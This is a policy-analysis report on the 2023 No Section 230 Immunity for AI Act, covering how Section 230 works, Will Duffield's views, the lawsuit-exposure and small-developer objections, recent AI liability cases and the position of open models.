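# Will Duffield's opposition to the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

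## Section 230, the 2023 bill and Will Duffield

Since 1996, a US federal law called Section 230 has generally shielded online services from liability for content that other people supply. On June 14, 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993) to remove that protection in cases involving generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video from a person's prompt. The bill failed on the Senate floor on December 13, 2023, as Hawley's office reported in *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents* (2023).

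Two objections to S. 1993 are attributed to Will Duffield, who studies online speech at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. The first is that the bill would allow a great many lawsuits. The second is that the cost of those lawsuits would fall hardest on smaller developers and on open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. No public statement by Duffield on the bill has turned up, though Cato's podcasts and blog posts from 2023 may contain one, so both objections must rest on the arguments of critics who did write about it.

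### How Section 230 works

Congress passed Section 230 as part of the Communications Decency Act, which aimed to protect children on the internet. Other parts of the act punished people for sending obscene or harassing material, while Section 230 left online services free to police their own pages. Its core is subsection (c)(1), a 26-word sentence that Brannon and Holmes (2024) quote in full in *Section 230*, a guide for members of Congress. The sentence forbids courts to treat a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider."

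The word "publisher" matters because a newspaper that prints a defamatory letter can be liable as its publisher, alongside the person who wrote it. Section 230(c)(1) generally shields online platforms from that liability for what their users post. If someone posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but generally cannot sue Facebook for carrying it.

An interactive computer service is, roughly, any service or system that lets many users access a computer server. Courts have read the term broadly, and Brannon and Holmes list Google, Facebook, Amazon and Craigslist among the companies that have qualified, along with web hosts and broadband companies. It can also include a library or an employer that gives people computer access. A chatbot that people use through a website would seem to qualify easily, but it is less clear whether someone who only posts a model's weights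 for others to download would.

An information content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part," for creating or developing a piece of content. A company can be both a content provider and a service that hosts other people's content. A newspaper's website, for example, provides its own articles but only hosts readers' comments, so Section 230 protects it from suits over the comments but not the articles.

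In less obvious cases, many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the test with a suit against Roommates.com, a roommate-matching site. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the site had contributed to housing discrimination through search and email systems that limited listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. But the court barred claims over an open text box where users described the roommate they wanted, even if those descriptions helped people discriminate. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, an appeals court denied protection to a website that had paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records and then sold them. Courts had not settled how the test applies to a chatbot's answers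 when the bill was introduced, and they still had not by October 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

Section 230's protection also depends on what the plaintiff alleges. Since the 1997 appeals decision in *Zeran v. America Online*, courts have used (c)(1) to bar claims over a publisher's usual decisions about whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content. This has defeated suits for defamation, negligence, housing discrimination and cyberstalking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024). Plaintiffs have done better when they alleged that a company failed to warn them of a danger or broke a promise. Claims that an online service has a flawed design have had mixed results.

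Section 230(c)(2)(A) separately protects a service from liability for restricting access, voluntarily and in good faith, to material that it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable." It is narrower than (c)(1) because it covers only removal, while courts apply (c)(1) to decisions to leave content up as well as to take it down. Unlike (c)(1), it also depends on the service's motive, and courts have found no good faith where a company removed content to hurt competition or on a pretext. Section 230(c)(2)(B) protects those who give others the technical means to block such material, including makers of filtering software.

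Subsection (e) already contains five exceptions. Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions, intellectual property claims such as copyright suits, or claims under the federal wiretapping law and similar state laws. States may enforce any law that is consistent with Section 230, which in practice overrides those that are not. Congress added the fifth exception in 2018 through a law called FOSTA, which let trafficking victims and state prosecutors pursue websites over sex trafficking.

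Lawyers usually call Section 230's protection an immunity, as the bill's title does. Its practical value to a company is largely that it can end a lawsuit early. A defendant can file a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end the case, and so avoid discovery, the costly stage in which each side must hand over documents and testimony. That advantage became less secure in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from the lawsuit itself. Mike Masnick attacked the ruling in Masnick and Beadon's *section 230* archive at the technology blog Techdirt, arguing that the law's true benefit was getting bogus cases thrown out as early as possible.

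### The text of S. 1993

The bill's operative text has two sentences, one that would have added a sixth exception to subsection (e) and one that would have defined generative AI. The exception in the official version, U.S. Congress' *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023), opens with the same wording as the 2018 sex trafficking exception. Under both, nothing in Section 230, "other than subsection (c)(2)(A)," shall "impair or limit" certain claims and charges.

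The 2018 exception applies only if the conduct behind the lawsuit amounts to one of the federal crimes it names. The exception in S. 1993 would have applied to a claim of any kind, so long as the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence by the interactive computer service."

"Use" covers a company that runs generative AI for its own purposes, and "provision" covers one that offers it to the public. "Involves" is a loose verb, and the text does not require that the AI produced the unlawful content, or that the company knew or should have known what its system was doing. Much of the later argument over the bill was about how broadly a court might read "involves."

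The closing phrase, "by the interactive computer service," narrows the bill's exception to services that use or provide the AI themselves. Suppose a man makes a fake nude image of a colleague with one company's image generator and posts it on another company's forum, which has no AI features, and the colleague sues him and both companies. The generator's owner could not invoke Section 230 because it provided the AI, but the forum still could because it neither used nor provided the AI. Even without the bill, Section 230 would not protect the man from claims over the image, since he is at least partly responsible for creating it.

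Only providers would have lost protection under S. 1993. Section 230 also protects "users," such as people who repost what others wrote, and the bill would not have changed that.

The bill's exception would have covered civil claims and criminal charges against providers under both federal and state law. Section 230 already allowed federal prosecutions and copyright claims, so the new exposure would have been to civil suits outside the existing exceptions and to state criminal charges. A state statute on any subject that Section 230 now overrides could have applied to an AI company if the company's conduct fell within the exception's trigger.

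The bill would have kept (c)(2)(A), which protects good-faith removal. A platform that used generative AI to moderate posts could still have defended itself under that provision if someone sued over a deleted post. But it would have had to rely on its good faith, whereas today it can usually rely on (c)(1) and keep its motives out of the case. For claims within the exception, the bill would also have removed the protection in (c)(2)(B) for suppliers of blocking tools.

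The bill defines generative AI as any AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts "or other forms of data" that a person provides. Because the definition is based on capability, a system would count even in a case where it had generated nothing. The bill does not explain "novel," set a threshold for a company's size or revenue, or mention open models.

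The bill would have removed a defense. It also would not have created a right to sue, or set any standard of care, duty or penalty for AI companies. If a chatbot falsely tells people that a man has been to prison for fraud, his claim is for defamation, under state law that existed long before chatbots. Under S. 1993, the company could not have used Section 230 as a defense, but the man would still have had to prove his claim, and the company could still have raised the First Amendment. The Congressional Research Service makes the general point that liability depends on whether some other law prohibits the activity and whether the plaintiff has a good case under it. This limits what the bill could have done for victims, but the worry about cost remains, because a company can spend a great deal on a lawsuit it wins.

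### Why the sponsors wanted it

Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They gave their reasons for the bill in a press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* (2023). Hawley drew on the example of social media, arguing that Congress should not repeat with generative AI the mistakes it had made "with Big Tech on Section 230," and that victims deserved their day in court. Blumenthal's argument was closer to product liability. He wanted AI companies to take responsibility for the business decisions they make while developing their products, without a legal shield. He called the bill a first step toward wider rules for AI.

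Their one example was deepfakes, lifelike false images of real people. They said ordinary people could now suffer "life-destroying consequences" over things they had never said or done, and that companies "complicit in this process" should answer for it in court. The harm is real, but the bill would have removed a company's Section 230 immunity whether or not the company was complicit. Even a company that had taken every reasonable precaution against deepfakes would have lost it. The precautions would have counted only later, for instance when a court decided whether the company had been negligent.

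The sponsors also described the bill's effect on existing law inconsistently. They said that it would "clarify" that Section 230 does not apply to claims about generative AI, but also that it "strips immunity from AI companies." The bill would have changed little for a simple chatbot if Section 230 never covered AI output, but would have removed a substantial protection if it did. The sponsors promised to "empower" Americans harmed by generative AI to sue, which is true only for people who already had a claim under some other law.

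For support, the bill's sponsors pointed to their hearing of May 16, 2023, where all three witnesses, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that Congress needed to act. The hearing took place a month before the bill existed, so it is weak evidence that any of the witnesses wanted this bill.

### Will Duffield's record

Duffield studies how government regulation and companies' private rules together shape what Americans can say online. He was a research assistant to John Samples at the Cato Institute, then a policy analyst, the title listed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Will Duffield* profile. Cato's *Will Duffield* page now lists him as an adjunct scholar. He has a master's degree in political theory from the London School of Economics and has written on internet decentralization and "jawboning," in which officials bully social media companies into changing their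 rules.

Duffield has discussed Section 230 in two Cato Institute recordings. In *Section 230 and the PACT Act*, he and Masnick commented on an earlier reform bill. In the other, he gave background before the Supreme Court considered liability under Section 230. Cato's summaries of the recordings give their subjects but not his position.

Duffield discussed AI with his Cato colleague Chelsea Follett in the Human Progress Podcast episode *How AI Could Shape the Future*, released on January 7, 2023, five months before the bill. In the transcript, he mentioned neither Section 230 nor any proposal like S. 1993, but he wanted rules under which "responsibility for misuse rests with the user rather than the tool or tool creator." He argued that a company may sell a printer without making sure that nobody prints government secrets on it, and that video recorders stayed legal although people could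 copy tapes with them. He applied the same reasoning to open models, saying that someone who retrains one to produce child sexual abuse imagery has committed the crime and should face prosecution.

The analogy is strongest when a user sets out to do harm. It is weaker when a user asks an innocent question and the chatbot invents a criminal record for somebody, because nobody has misused the chatbot and a printer does not add its own sentences.

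Duffield had open models in mind for much of the conversation. He objected to a letter in which, by his account, Representative Anna Eshoo called such models unsafe because users can modify them outside any company's platform. He said that standard left no real way to democratize AI. He expected restrictions on access to widen existing gaps in wealth and power, and to push development toward government and the military. He also argued that generative AI tools are speech tools, which the First Amendment protects as it protects the printing press. He thought it was too early for much regulation because nobody yet knew how people would use or misuse the tools.

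Duffield did worry that an AI assistant could help an incompetent terrorist build a bomb. Deepfakes worried him less because he thought a fake persuades people only in a believable context. He cited the false video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to lay down their arms, which convinced nobody. His argument addresses propaganda more than the harm to the private person in the sponsors' example, whom a fake can humiliate even when viewers know it is fake.

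Duffield is not among the people on record about S. 1993 itself. The Cato scholar in Cohen's (2023) December article on the bill for the Daily Caller, *The Senate Is Considering An AI Bill*, was Jennifer Huddleston. The next day, ten organizations and one individual, Joshua Levine of the American Action Forum, sent the Senate's leaders a letter opposing the bill, published by the R Street Institute (2023). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation signed it alongside free-market groups such as the Competitive Enterprise Institute, but Cato did not.

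## How the bill would expose AI services to lawsuits

No text by Duffield on S. 1993 was available for this report, so the clearest version of the lawsuit objection is Mike Masnick's, in Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*, written soon after the sponsors introduced the bill. Masnick uses a Google search to show what a company would lose if it couldn't use Section 230 to end a lawsuit early.

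If someone sues Google because its automatic summary of some web pages seems to defame them, Google can currently file a fairly simple motion to dismiss that cites Section 230. Under the bill, Google would have to argue that an algorithm cannot know whether a summary is false. Masnick thinks Google would probably still win, but perhaps not until after discovery, at summary judgment, when a judge can decide a case on the evidence without a trial. The coalition that wrote to the Senate's leaders in December 2023 warned in its letter, published by the R Street Institute, that plaintiffs could use the threat of a long case to extract settlements even for meritless claims.

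Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, warned that without Section 230, people could goad a chatbot into unlawful answers and then sue over them. She made the argument in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), three months before the bill. Defamation law already limits such suits, since a false statement has to reach someone other than the plaintiff.

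The bill would have removed only one ground for dismissing a lawsuit. A company could still move to dismiss on other grounds, for instance that only the plaintiff saw the allegedly defamatory statement. So how much the bill would have increased AI companies' exposure to lawsuits depends on how often those other grounds succeed before discovery, and on whether Section 230 protects these companies in the first place.

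### Two test cases

In the R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, Adam Thierer and Shoshana Weissmann illustrate the bill's effect with an example about the actor Tony Danza. ChatGPT refuses a user's request for a harmful lie about Danza. When the user tells it to assume that Danza hates puppies and to make up a reason, it produces a story about a rare allergy, with a note that the story is fiction. Someone could remove the note and publish the rest as fact, leaving OpenAI facing liability for "content the user forced it to assemble."

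If Danza sued today, the user would have no Section 230 defense because they helped create the story. OpenAI would argue that the user supplied the lie, and Danza would answer that ChatGPT supplied the allergy. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI had materially contributed to what made the story unlawful, and could rule either way. Under S. 1993, the court would not reach that question, because OpenAI would have no Section 230 defense against a claim about generative AI it provided.

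But Thierer and Weissmann go too far when they conclude that the AI company "would be liable too." Saying that someone is allergic to puppies hardly damages their reputation. Even if the claim were more damaging, OpenAI would have sent the story only to a user who had asked for fiction and knew it was fiction. And because Danza is a public figure, he would have to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI would very probably win, and the bill would only have removed a cheaper way of winning, if Section 230 provides one now.

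The coalition also argued that S. 1993 would be unjust in cases like this one because it would remove protection from providers but not from users. Someone who manipulated ChatGPT into producing a libel, the signatories said, could repost it with immunity while OpenAI faced the lawsuit. This argument seems wrong about the manipulator, who is at least partly responsible for creating the libel and so isn't protected by Section 230 anyway. It better fits an innocent person who passes the libel on.

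The coalition's point about moderation is harder to answer. If someone writes a false accusation without AI and posts it on a forum that screens posts with a generative model such as GPT-4, Section 230 protects the forum today. Under S. 1993, the victim could argue that the forum's conduct "involves the use" of generative AI, because the model checked the post and let it through. The signatories argued that it would not matter that the model wrote nothing, since the bill defines generative AI by what a system is able to generate.

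A court could read the bill more narrowly. The exception applies to "the conduct underlying the claim," and if the claim is only that the forum published a libel, the AI screening tool is arguably not part of that conduct. But a plaintiff's lawyer could make it part of the conduct by adding a claim that the forum carelessly relied on the tool. The forum would then have to argue about its moderation system before it could use Section 230. The sponsors could have avoided this by limiting the exception to content that a service's own AI generated.

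The signatories applied the same reading much more broadly. They argued that predictive text and perhaps grammar checkers would count as generative AI, and that a platform offering such tools cannot tell which posts were written with them. The platform would have to drop the tools or risk a lawsuit over every post, which they considered close to a full repeal of Section 230. This follows only if courts read "involves" about as broadly as the word allows, but a company deciding whether to add an AI feature would have had to plan for that reading until a court ruled it out.

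Some of the other warnings were wrong about the law. The R Street Institute's *10 Favorite Tools the Blumenthal-Hawley AI Bill Would Destroy* says Google would be liable for tax fraud if a user checked the grammar of false tax documents with Gemini, even if Google knew nothing about it. Section 230 has never blocked federal prosecutions, and removing it would not make a company guilty of fraud it knew nothing about. The list also says phone makers would be liable for every photo because their cameras use AI, but a camera is not obviously an interactive computer service and may have no Section 230 protection to lose. The example of Grammarly polishing a user's libel of Taylor Swift is more realistic, because the company's AI rewrites the unlawful text.

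The coalition also worried about liability under state law. In March 2023 a Texas legislator introduced a bill to create civil liability for online services that let Texans see material helping them obtain abortion pills. Section 230 would have blocked enforcement of such a law. Under S. 1993, Texas could have enforced it against a service that provided generative AI, or perhaps one that only used it for moderation, unless the First Amendment prevented it.

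### Whether AI companies have immunity to lose

In February 2023, four months before the bill, Matt Perault argued in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* that courts would probably treat a chatbot's output as the company's own content. Perault based this on the words "in part" in the statute's definition of a content provider, and pointed out that ChatGPT writes the text itself, whereas Twitter does not draft its users' tweets and most Google results just identify existing websites.

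Senator Ron Wyden and former Representative Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, agreed. Cox told the Washington Post in 2023 that when someone challenges ChatGPT's content as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense," according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). Their view does not bind courts, which must interpret the words Congress passed. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion during a Supreme Court argument in February 2023, though only in passing and in a case about recommendations.

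Miers argued the opposite by comparing ChatGPT to search engines. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, the Sixth Circuit applied Section 230 to the snippets Google automatically generates to summarize search results, because the snippets came entirely from other people's pages. In *Obado v. Magedson*, a court extended the protection to autocomplete suggestions. In a Techdirt article, Miers argued that ChatGPT is a similar tool because it responds to a user's prompt with material derived from what other people wrote. Miers also compared ChatGPT to the blank comment box in the Roommates.com case, where users were responsible for whatever they typed.

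The comparison is weak because a snippet repeats words that somebody else published, while a crime invented by a chatbot may have no earlier author. Miers admitted in a reply to a reader that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest," and preferred to say that the user who writes the prompt creates the content. That argument works fairly well for the Danza example but badly when a user asks an honest question and gets a false accusation back.

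If courts decided that the chatbot itself was the other content provider, the victim could not sue the company, because of Section 230, or the chatbot, because it is not a legal person. This would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone," law professor Eugene Volokh wrote in a 2023 paper that Reason quotes.

Miers has since changed her mind. She told Reason in 2026 that AI providers are "at least partial 'creators'" of what their systems produce, which puts them outside Section 230. She still thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards, and she wants Congress to write a new immunity suited to generative AI.

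Under Perault's view, a company that uses a language model only to rank search results or highlight passages in them might still keep its protection. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) similarly concludes that the Section 230 analysis depends heavily on a system's technical details. The bill would have removed protection for all generative AI regardless of those details, which is why Reason called it a "big mistake."

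Masnick asked why Hawley and Blumenthal would need the bill if Section 230 did not cover AI companies. One answer is that a legislature can settle a doubtful question before courts get it wrong. But his question does point to a weakness in the prediction of a flood of lawsuits. If Perault, Cox and Wyden are right, people could already sue chatbot companies over most of what their chatbots produce. In that case, the bill would have changed more for websites that host other people's posts and also use generative AI, because they undoubtedly have Section 230 protection to lose.

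### What has happened in court

Two rulings about Facebook scam ads show the difference. On March 24, 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, decided two motions by Meta to dismiss suits over ads that promoted schemes to inflate Chinese penny stocks. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) describes both rulings.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who said scam ads had tricked them alleged that Meta's generative AI had written some of the false text and made some of the images. The judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defense because he or she considered that text "the creation of Meta", even though scammers had supplied the idea. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, call this conclusion unprecedented. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, scammers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses in fake endorsements. The plaintiffs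 alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, and Section 230 barred their claims.

*Bouck* is good evidence for Perault's reading, although it is one trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations. S. 1993 might have changed a case like *Suddeth*. Meta offers generative AI to advertisers, so the plaintiffs would have had good reason to argue that its conduct involved providing generative AI.

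In June 2026 the judge in *Bouck* dismissed the suit because a federal securities statute barred it, and in July another judge dismissed two similar suits on the same ground. A company without Section 230 can therefore still win before discovery if it has another strong legal defense.

Companies that only run chatbots have mostly defended themselves in court on grounds other than Section 230. Quinn Emanuel's *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026), a law firm's review of the early cases, found that many depended on product liability, negligence or defamation law, and not on Section 230.

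Radio host Mark Walters filed *Walters v. OpenAI* in June 2023, the month the bill was introduced, after ChatGPT gave a user a response suggesting that Walters had embezzled from a gun rights group. A Georgia judge denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss in January 2024, as Brown and Hummel (2024) reported in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*. OpenAI won at summary judgment in May 2025. The court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce false answers showed it had not been negligent. The case took almost exactly the course Masnick predicted, with OpenAI needing nearly two years to defeat a weak claim, even though S. 1993 was not in force.

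*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns a minor's allegedly harmful conversations with a chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the case, holding that the company plausibly owed a duty of care because the risks of a humanlike chatbot were foreseeable. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who worked on the case against the company, told Fortune that Character Technologies had not claimed a Section 230 defense.

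The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI* suggested that *Raine v. OpenAI* might produce the first significant ruling on an AI company's liability for harm to its users, but no Section 230 ruling in the case has turned up. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three other suits, over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that OpenAI is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

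In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued over 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including that he had sexually assaulted women and had a criminal record. Google argued that he had not adequately alleged that anyone else received the statements, that Google acted with the required knowledge or recklessness, or that he suffered damages. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court rejected all three arguments on July 24, 2026, and did not mention Section 230 in her opinion. The case now goes to discovery. Starbuck had earlier brought a similar suit against Meta and dropped it, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

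Delaware makes it unusually easy to get past a motion to dismiss, and another court might have stopped the case sooner. Adams asked only whether Starbuck could possibly succeed, so she accepted for the time being his allegation that Google's AI had reported giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that the AI's output was unreliable evidence, since Starbuck's whole complaint was about its falsehoods, but she left that question for later.

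For chatbots, these cases support the critics' account of how a lawsuit can drag on, but they weaken the claim that S. 1993 would have been the cause. The critics' argument is stronger for hosts, which Section 230 still protects. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* covers one example, in which a federal judge in California dismissed a suit over scam apps in Google's app store, with permission to refile. Courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers recommendation algorithms. The Third Circuit let some claims over TikTok's algorithm proceed in 2024, while a New York appeals court held in 2025 that Section 230 protects such algorithms.

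### The case for letting people sue

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, defended liability in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026. He argued that Section 230 as written does not cover a chatbot's output, because the company is significantly responsible for creating it. He still wanted Congress to say so, because courts had stretched the law since *Zeran* and might do so again. An extract in the Institute for Family Studies' *Learning From Section 230* adds that Congress should not give "broad, essentially unchangeable immunity" to an industry it does not yet understand.

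The simplest reason for liability is to compensate people who are harmed. Someone a chatbot falsely accuses may have nobody to sue except the AI service, particularly if the user asked an innocent question. Senator Josh Hawley said parents could "go into court, same terms as anybody else" under the bill, according to his office. That argument has some merit, but S. 1993 would have given the same access to people with weak claims against websites that merely hosted a post.

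Liability can also make companies more careful. Although Perault worried a good deal about its drawbacks, he accepted that it would push engineers to design products that produce less harmful content. In 2023, Miers feared that losing Section 230 could instead discourage companies from building guardrails. *Walters* is some evidence against her view, since OpenAI's warnings and its work on false answers helped it win. Starbuck's case may give companies a reason to answer complaints, because he alleges that he notified Google's legal department before the 22 statements appeared and that Google did nothing.

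The incentive can also do harm, because a company that cannot predict which answers will bring a lawsuit may refuse lawful requests or keep a useful feature off the market. Perault expected companies to censor legitimate speech for this reason and thought they might have to alter their products from state to state.

AI companies would still have had defenses under S. 1993. A public figure such as Starbuck must eventually prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the people responsible at the company knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. The Supreme Court derived that rule from the First Amendment, so no exception to Section 230 could remove it. Defendants can also argue that they owed no duty to the victim or did not cause the harm. In the Florida State litigation, OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense, which the widow of one victim disputes, according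 to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

But many of these defenses depend on facts, and a judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally has to accept the plaintiff's version of the facts. Google told Adams that it warns users about errors and that manipulative prompts had probably produced the AI's supposed admission of bias. Either point might win the case, but she would not rule on them before discovery.

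## Smaller developers and open models

A defense that depends on facts helps only a company that can afford to litigate until a judge considers those facts. Will Duffield made a similar point about small websites in an October 2020 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, which was about to question the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter about Section 230. Duffield (2020) wrote that large platforms might be able to fight meritless lawsuits, but smaller ones "don't have the resources to fight off constant claims" over what their users say. His examples were Ravelry, a community site for knitters, and Armslist, which runs classified ads for firearms.

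Duffield described Section 230 as a ladder for new companies, since a startup could tell investors that it would have the same protection as Facebook. He wrote that changing the law would mean "sawing off the ladder." But he was writing about services that host other people's speech, more than two years before S. 1993. A startup that runs its own chatbot may already lack that protection.

Other critics have applied the argument to AI. In R Street's *Google's AI answers could come back to bite it*, Adam Thierer said that small AI firms and open-source developers "could be decimated as frivolous legal claims accumulate," though he was discussing AI liability in general. Bailey (2023) reported in *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish*, on the day the sponsors introduced S. 1993, Jess Miers's objection that independent developers were not equipped for the litigation the bill would bring. Cistulli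 wrote in *Generative AI Meets Section 230* that OpenAI could afford an extensive defense in *Walters* that most young companies could not.

### What a lawsuit costs

The startup advocacy group Engine asked in-house and outside lawyers what companies pay to defend lawsuits over their users' posts. Engine's *Primer* estimates that a motion to dismiss usually costs $15,000 to $40,000 and can cost $80,000, even if Section 230 is the only defense it raises. Defending a case through discovery costs from $100,000 to more than $500,000, though most of the lawyers could only guess at that figure.

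Some defendants try a cheaper option, an early motion for summary judgment on a simple factual question such as who wrote a post. Limited discovery costs about $30,000 and the legal work another $30,000 to $70,000, and a company that loses may not get a second chance. The figures are from 2019, and Engine confirmed them for 2021 in *Startups, Content Moderation, and Section 230*. Engine opposes weakening Section 230, which is a reason for some caution about the top of each range.

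Kate Tummarello (2024), Engine's executive director, told a House subcommittee that the average seed-stage startup has about $55,000 a month for all its expenses, including salaries. Suppose someone sues both such a startup and a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year. A $40,000 motion to dismiss would take about 22 days of the startup's budget and 21 minutes of the laboratory's. If both cases went through discovery at $500,000 each, the startup would use up nine months of its budget and the laboratory less than four and a half hours. The startup might run out of money before it won, and even if it won, it would not normally recover its legal fees.

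The laboratory would probably pay more than a small developer to defend a lawsuit, because a large company has more documents to search and more money at stake. YouTube spent over $100 million defending itself against copyright claims, which Section 230 doesn't block. Veoh, a smaller video site, won a similar case on nearly the same grounds and went bankrupt anyway. Legal costs rise with a company's size, but much more slowly than its ability to pay them.

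S. 1993 would probably have raised these costs more for a small forum that used generative AI to screen posts than for a startup that only ran a chatbot. Tummarello testified that startups lack the thousands of moderators that large platforms employ, and that AI tools can help them find bad posts, although people still have to review the posts. A forum that gave up generative tools to be sure of keeping its Section 230 protection would need more moderators, which a large company can more easily afford.

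### Whether liability keeps small companies out

Engine's figures cover the cost of a lawsuit but not how often startups are sued. If a startup has a one in twenty chance of being sued each year, and S. 1993 raises the cost of defending a lawsuit from $40,000 to $500,000, its expected cost rises from $2,000 to $25,000 a year. The extra $23,000 is about 3.5% of the yearly budget of Tummarello's average startup. If the chance is one in two, the extra cost is $230,000, more than a third of the budget. No published estimate of the actual chance was found.

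At the lower rate, insurance could turn a small risk of ruin into a regular payment. However, the insurer would charge more than the expected cost and would have few generative AI cases on which to base its price.

Tummarello pointed out that plaintiffs often pay their lawyers out of whatever they win, while a defendant must pay from the first day. That makes it cheap to sue a startup, but a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings also wants a defendant with money. According to an essay on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a small number of "deep pocket, attractive defendants," such as OpenAI and Microsoft, will probably produce much of the misinformation that AI generates. Small companies would still have to worry about people who only want a quick settlement, because settling for $10,000 is cheaper than filing a motion to dismiss.

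Daphne Keller told a Senate hearing that today's giants could survive the legal costs they would face without Section 230 "but their smaller rivals could not," according to IAPP's *Section 230 at 30*. Duffield's Cato colleague David Inserra also argues that wider liability would entrench incumbents, in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*. Veoh's bankruptcy fits these predictions, but it is one case, and startups fail for many reasons.

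Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that Covid vaccines, rocket launches and cell towers all had legal protection from liability. These examples suggest that the protection helped, but to know how much, we would need to count the technologies that succeeded under ordinary liability.

### Open models

On the Human Progress Podcast, Duffield worried about rules that would restrict access to open models, but he had no objection to companies choosing to keep their models closed. S. 1993 would not have restricted access to any model, so it could have hurt open models only by making people afraid to release, host or build on them.

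Developers of open models have a particular reason to fear liability because they lose control of what they release. Duffield described how OpenAI changed ChatGPT after users found prompts that got around its limits. A developer who has published a model's weights can release a safer version, but can't change the copies people have already downloaded or make anyone switch. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machine, where the developer can't see the prompts or answers. Users can also retrain their copies to remove safeguards, or leave out the kind of warnings that helped OpenAI win *Walters*. Law360's *Calif. Bill, NTIA Report Illustrate Open-Model AI Safety Debate* calls this "irrevocable accessibility."

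S. 1993 would probably have taken no immunity from someone who only publishes model weights. The bill applied only to providers of interactive computer services, which let many users access a server. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* argues that most companies offering language models resemble such providers. That is plausible for a chatbot on a company's own servers, but a model running on somebody's laptop doesn't give anyone access to a server. A university group that posts weights on another organization's site might count as a user of that site, and the bill did not change the protection for users.

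Meta is a harder case because it runs online services and also released the LLaMA models. A plaintiff could argue that releasing the weights was "provision" of generative AI. Meta could answer that the bill required provision "by the interactive computer service," and that Facebook had not provided the models.

The sponsors knew about open models. Eight days before they introduced the bill, they wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about LLaMA, according to a footnote in the Abundance Institute's *Regulating Machine Learning Open Source Software*. Mostaque (2023) had also made the case for open models to the sponsors' subcommittee in May 2023, in *The Importance of Open Models for Transparency, Competition, and Resilience in AI*, on behalf of Stability AI, which develops image models.

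A site that hosts other people's models would have faced more legal risk. GitHub and Hugging Face are plainly interactive computer services, and Section 230 gives them a good defense when someone sues them as the publisher of a file a user uploaded. Under S. 1993, a plaintiff could argue that offering a model for download is "provision" of generative AI. The site might reply that weights are not an "artificial intelligence system" until somebody runs them, but that reply would fail if visitors could try the model on the site.

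A host can't test every model for everything a user might do with it, so it might remove the ones that seemed most likely to lead to a lawsuit. This seems the most likely way the bill could have hurt open models. Three months before the bill was introduced, GitHub's *Don't leave developers behind in the Section 230 debate* (2023) urged policymakers who wanted to narrow Section 230, including over AI, to keep the law supportive of developers, startups and nonprofits.

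The bill would clearly have covered a company that offers the public a chatbot built on a modified open model, because the company provides both the service and the AI. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in GZERO's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology. He said the company might then have a claim against the model's original developer, but much would depend on how the company had fine-tuned the model.

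The original developer isn't always obvious. A research team at LMU Munich released the first version of the image model Stable Diffusion, the company Runway released version 1.5, and Stability AI took over with version 2.

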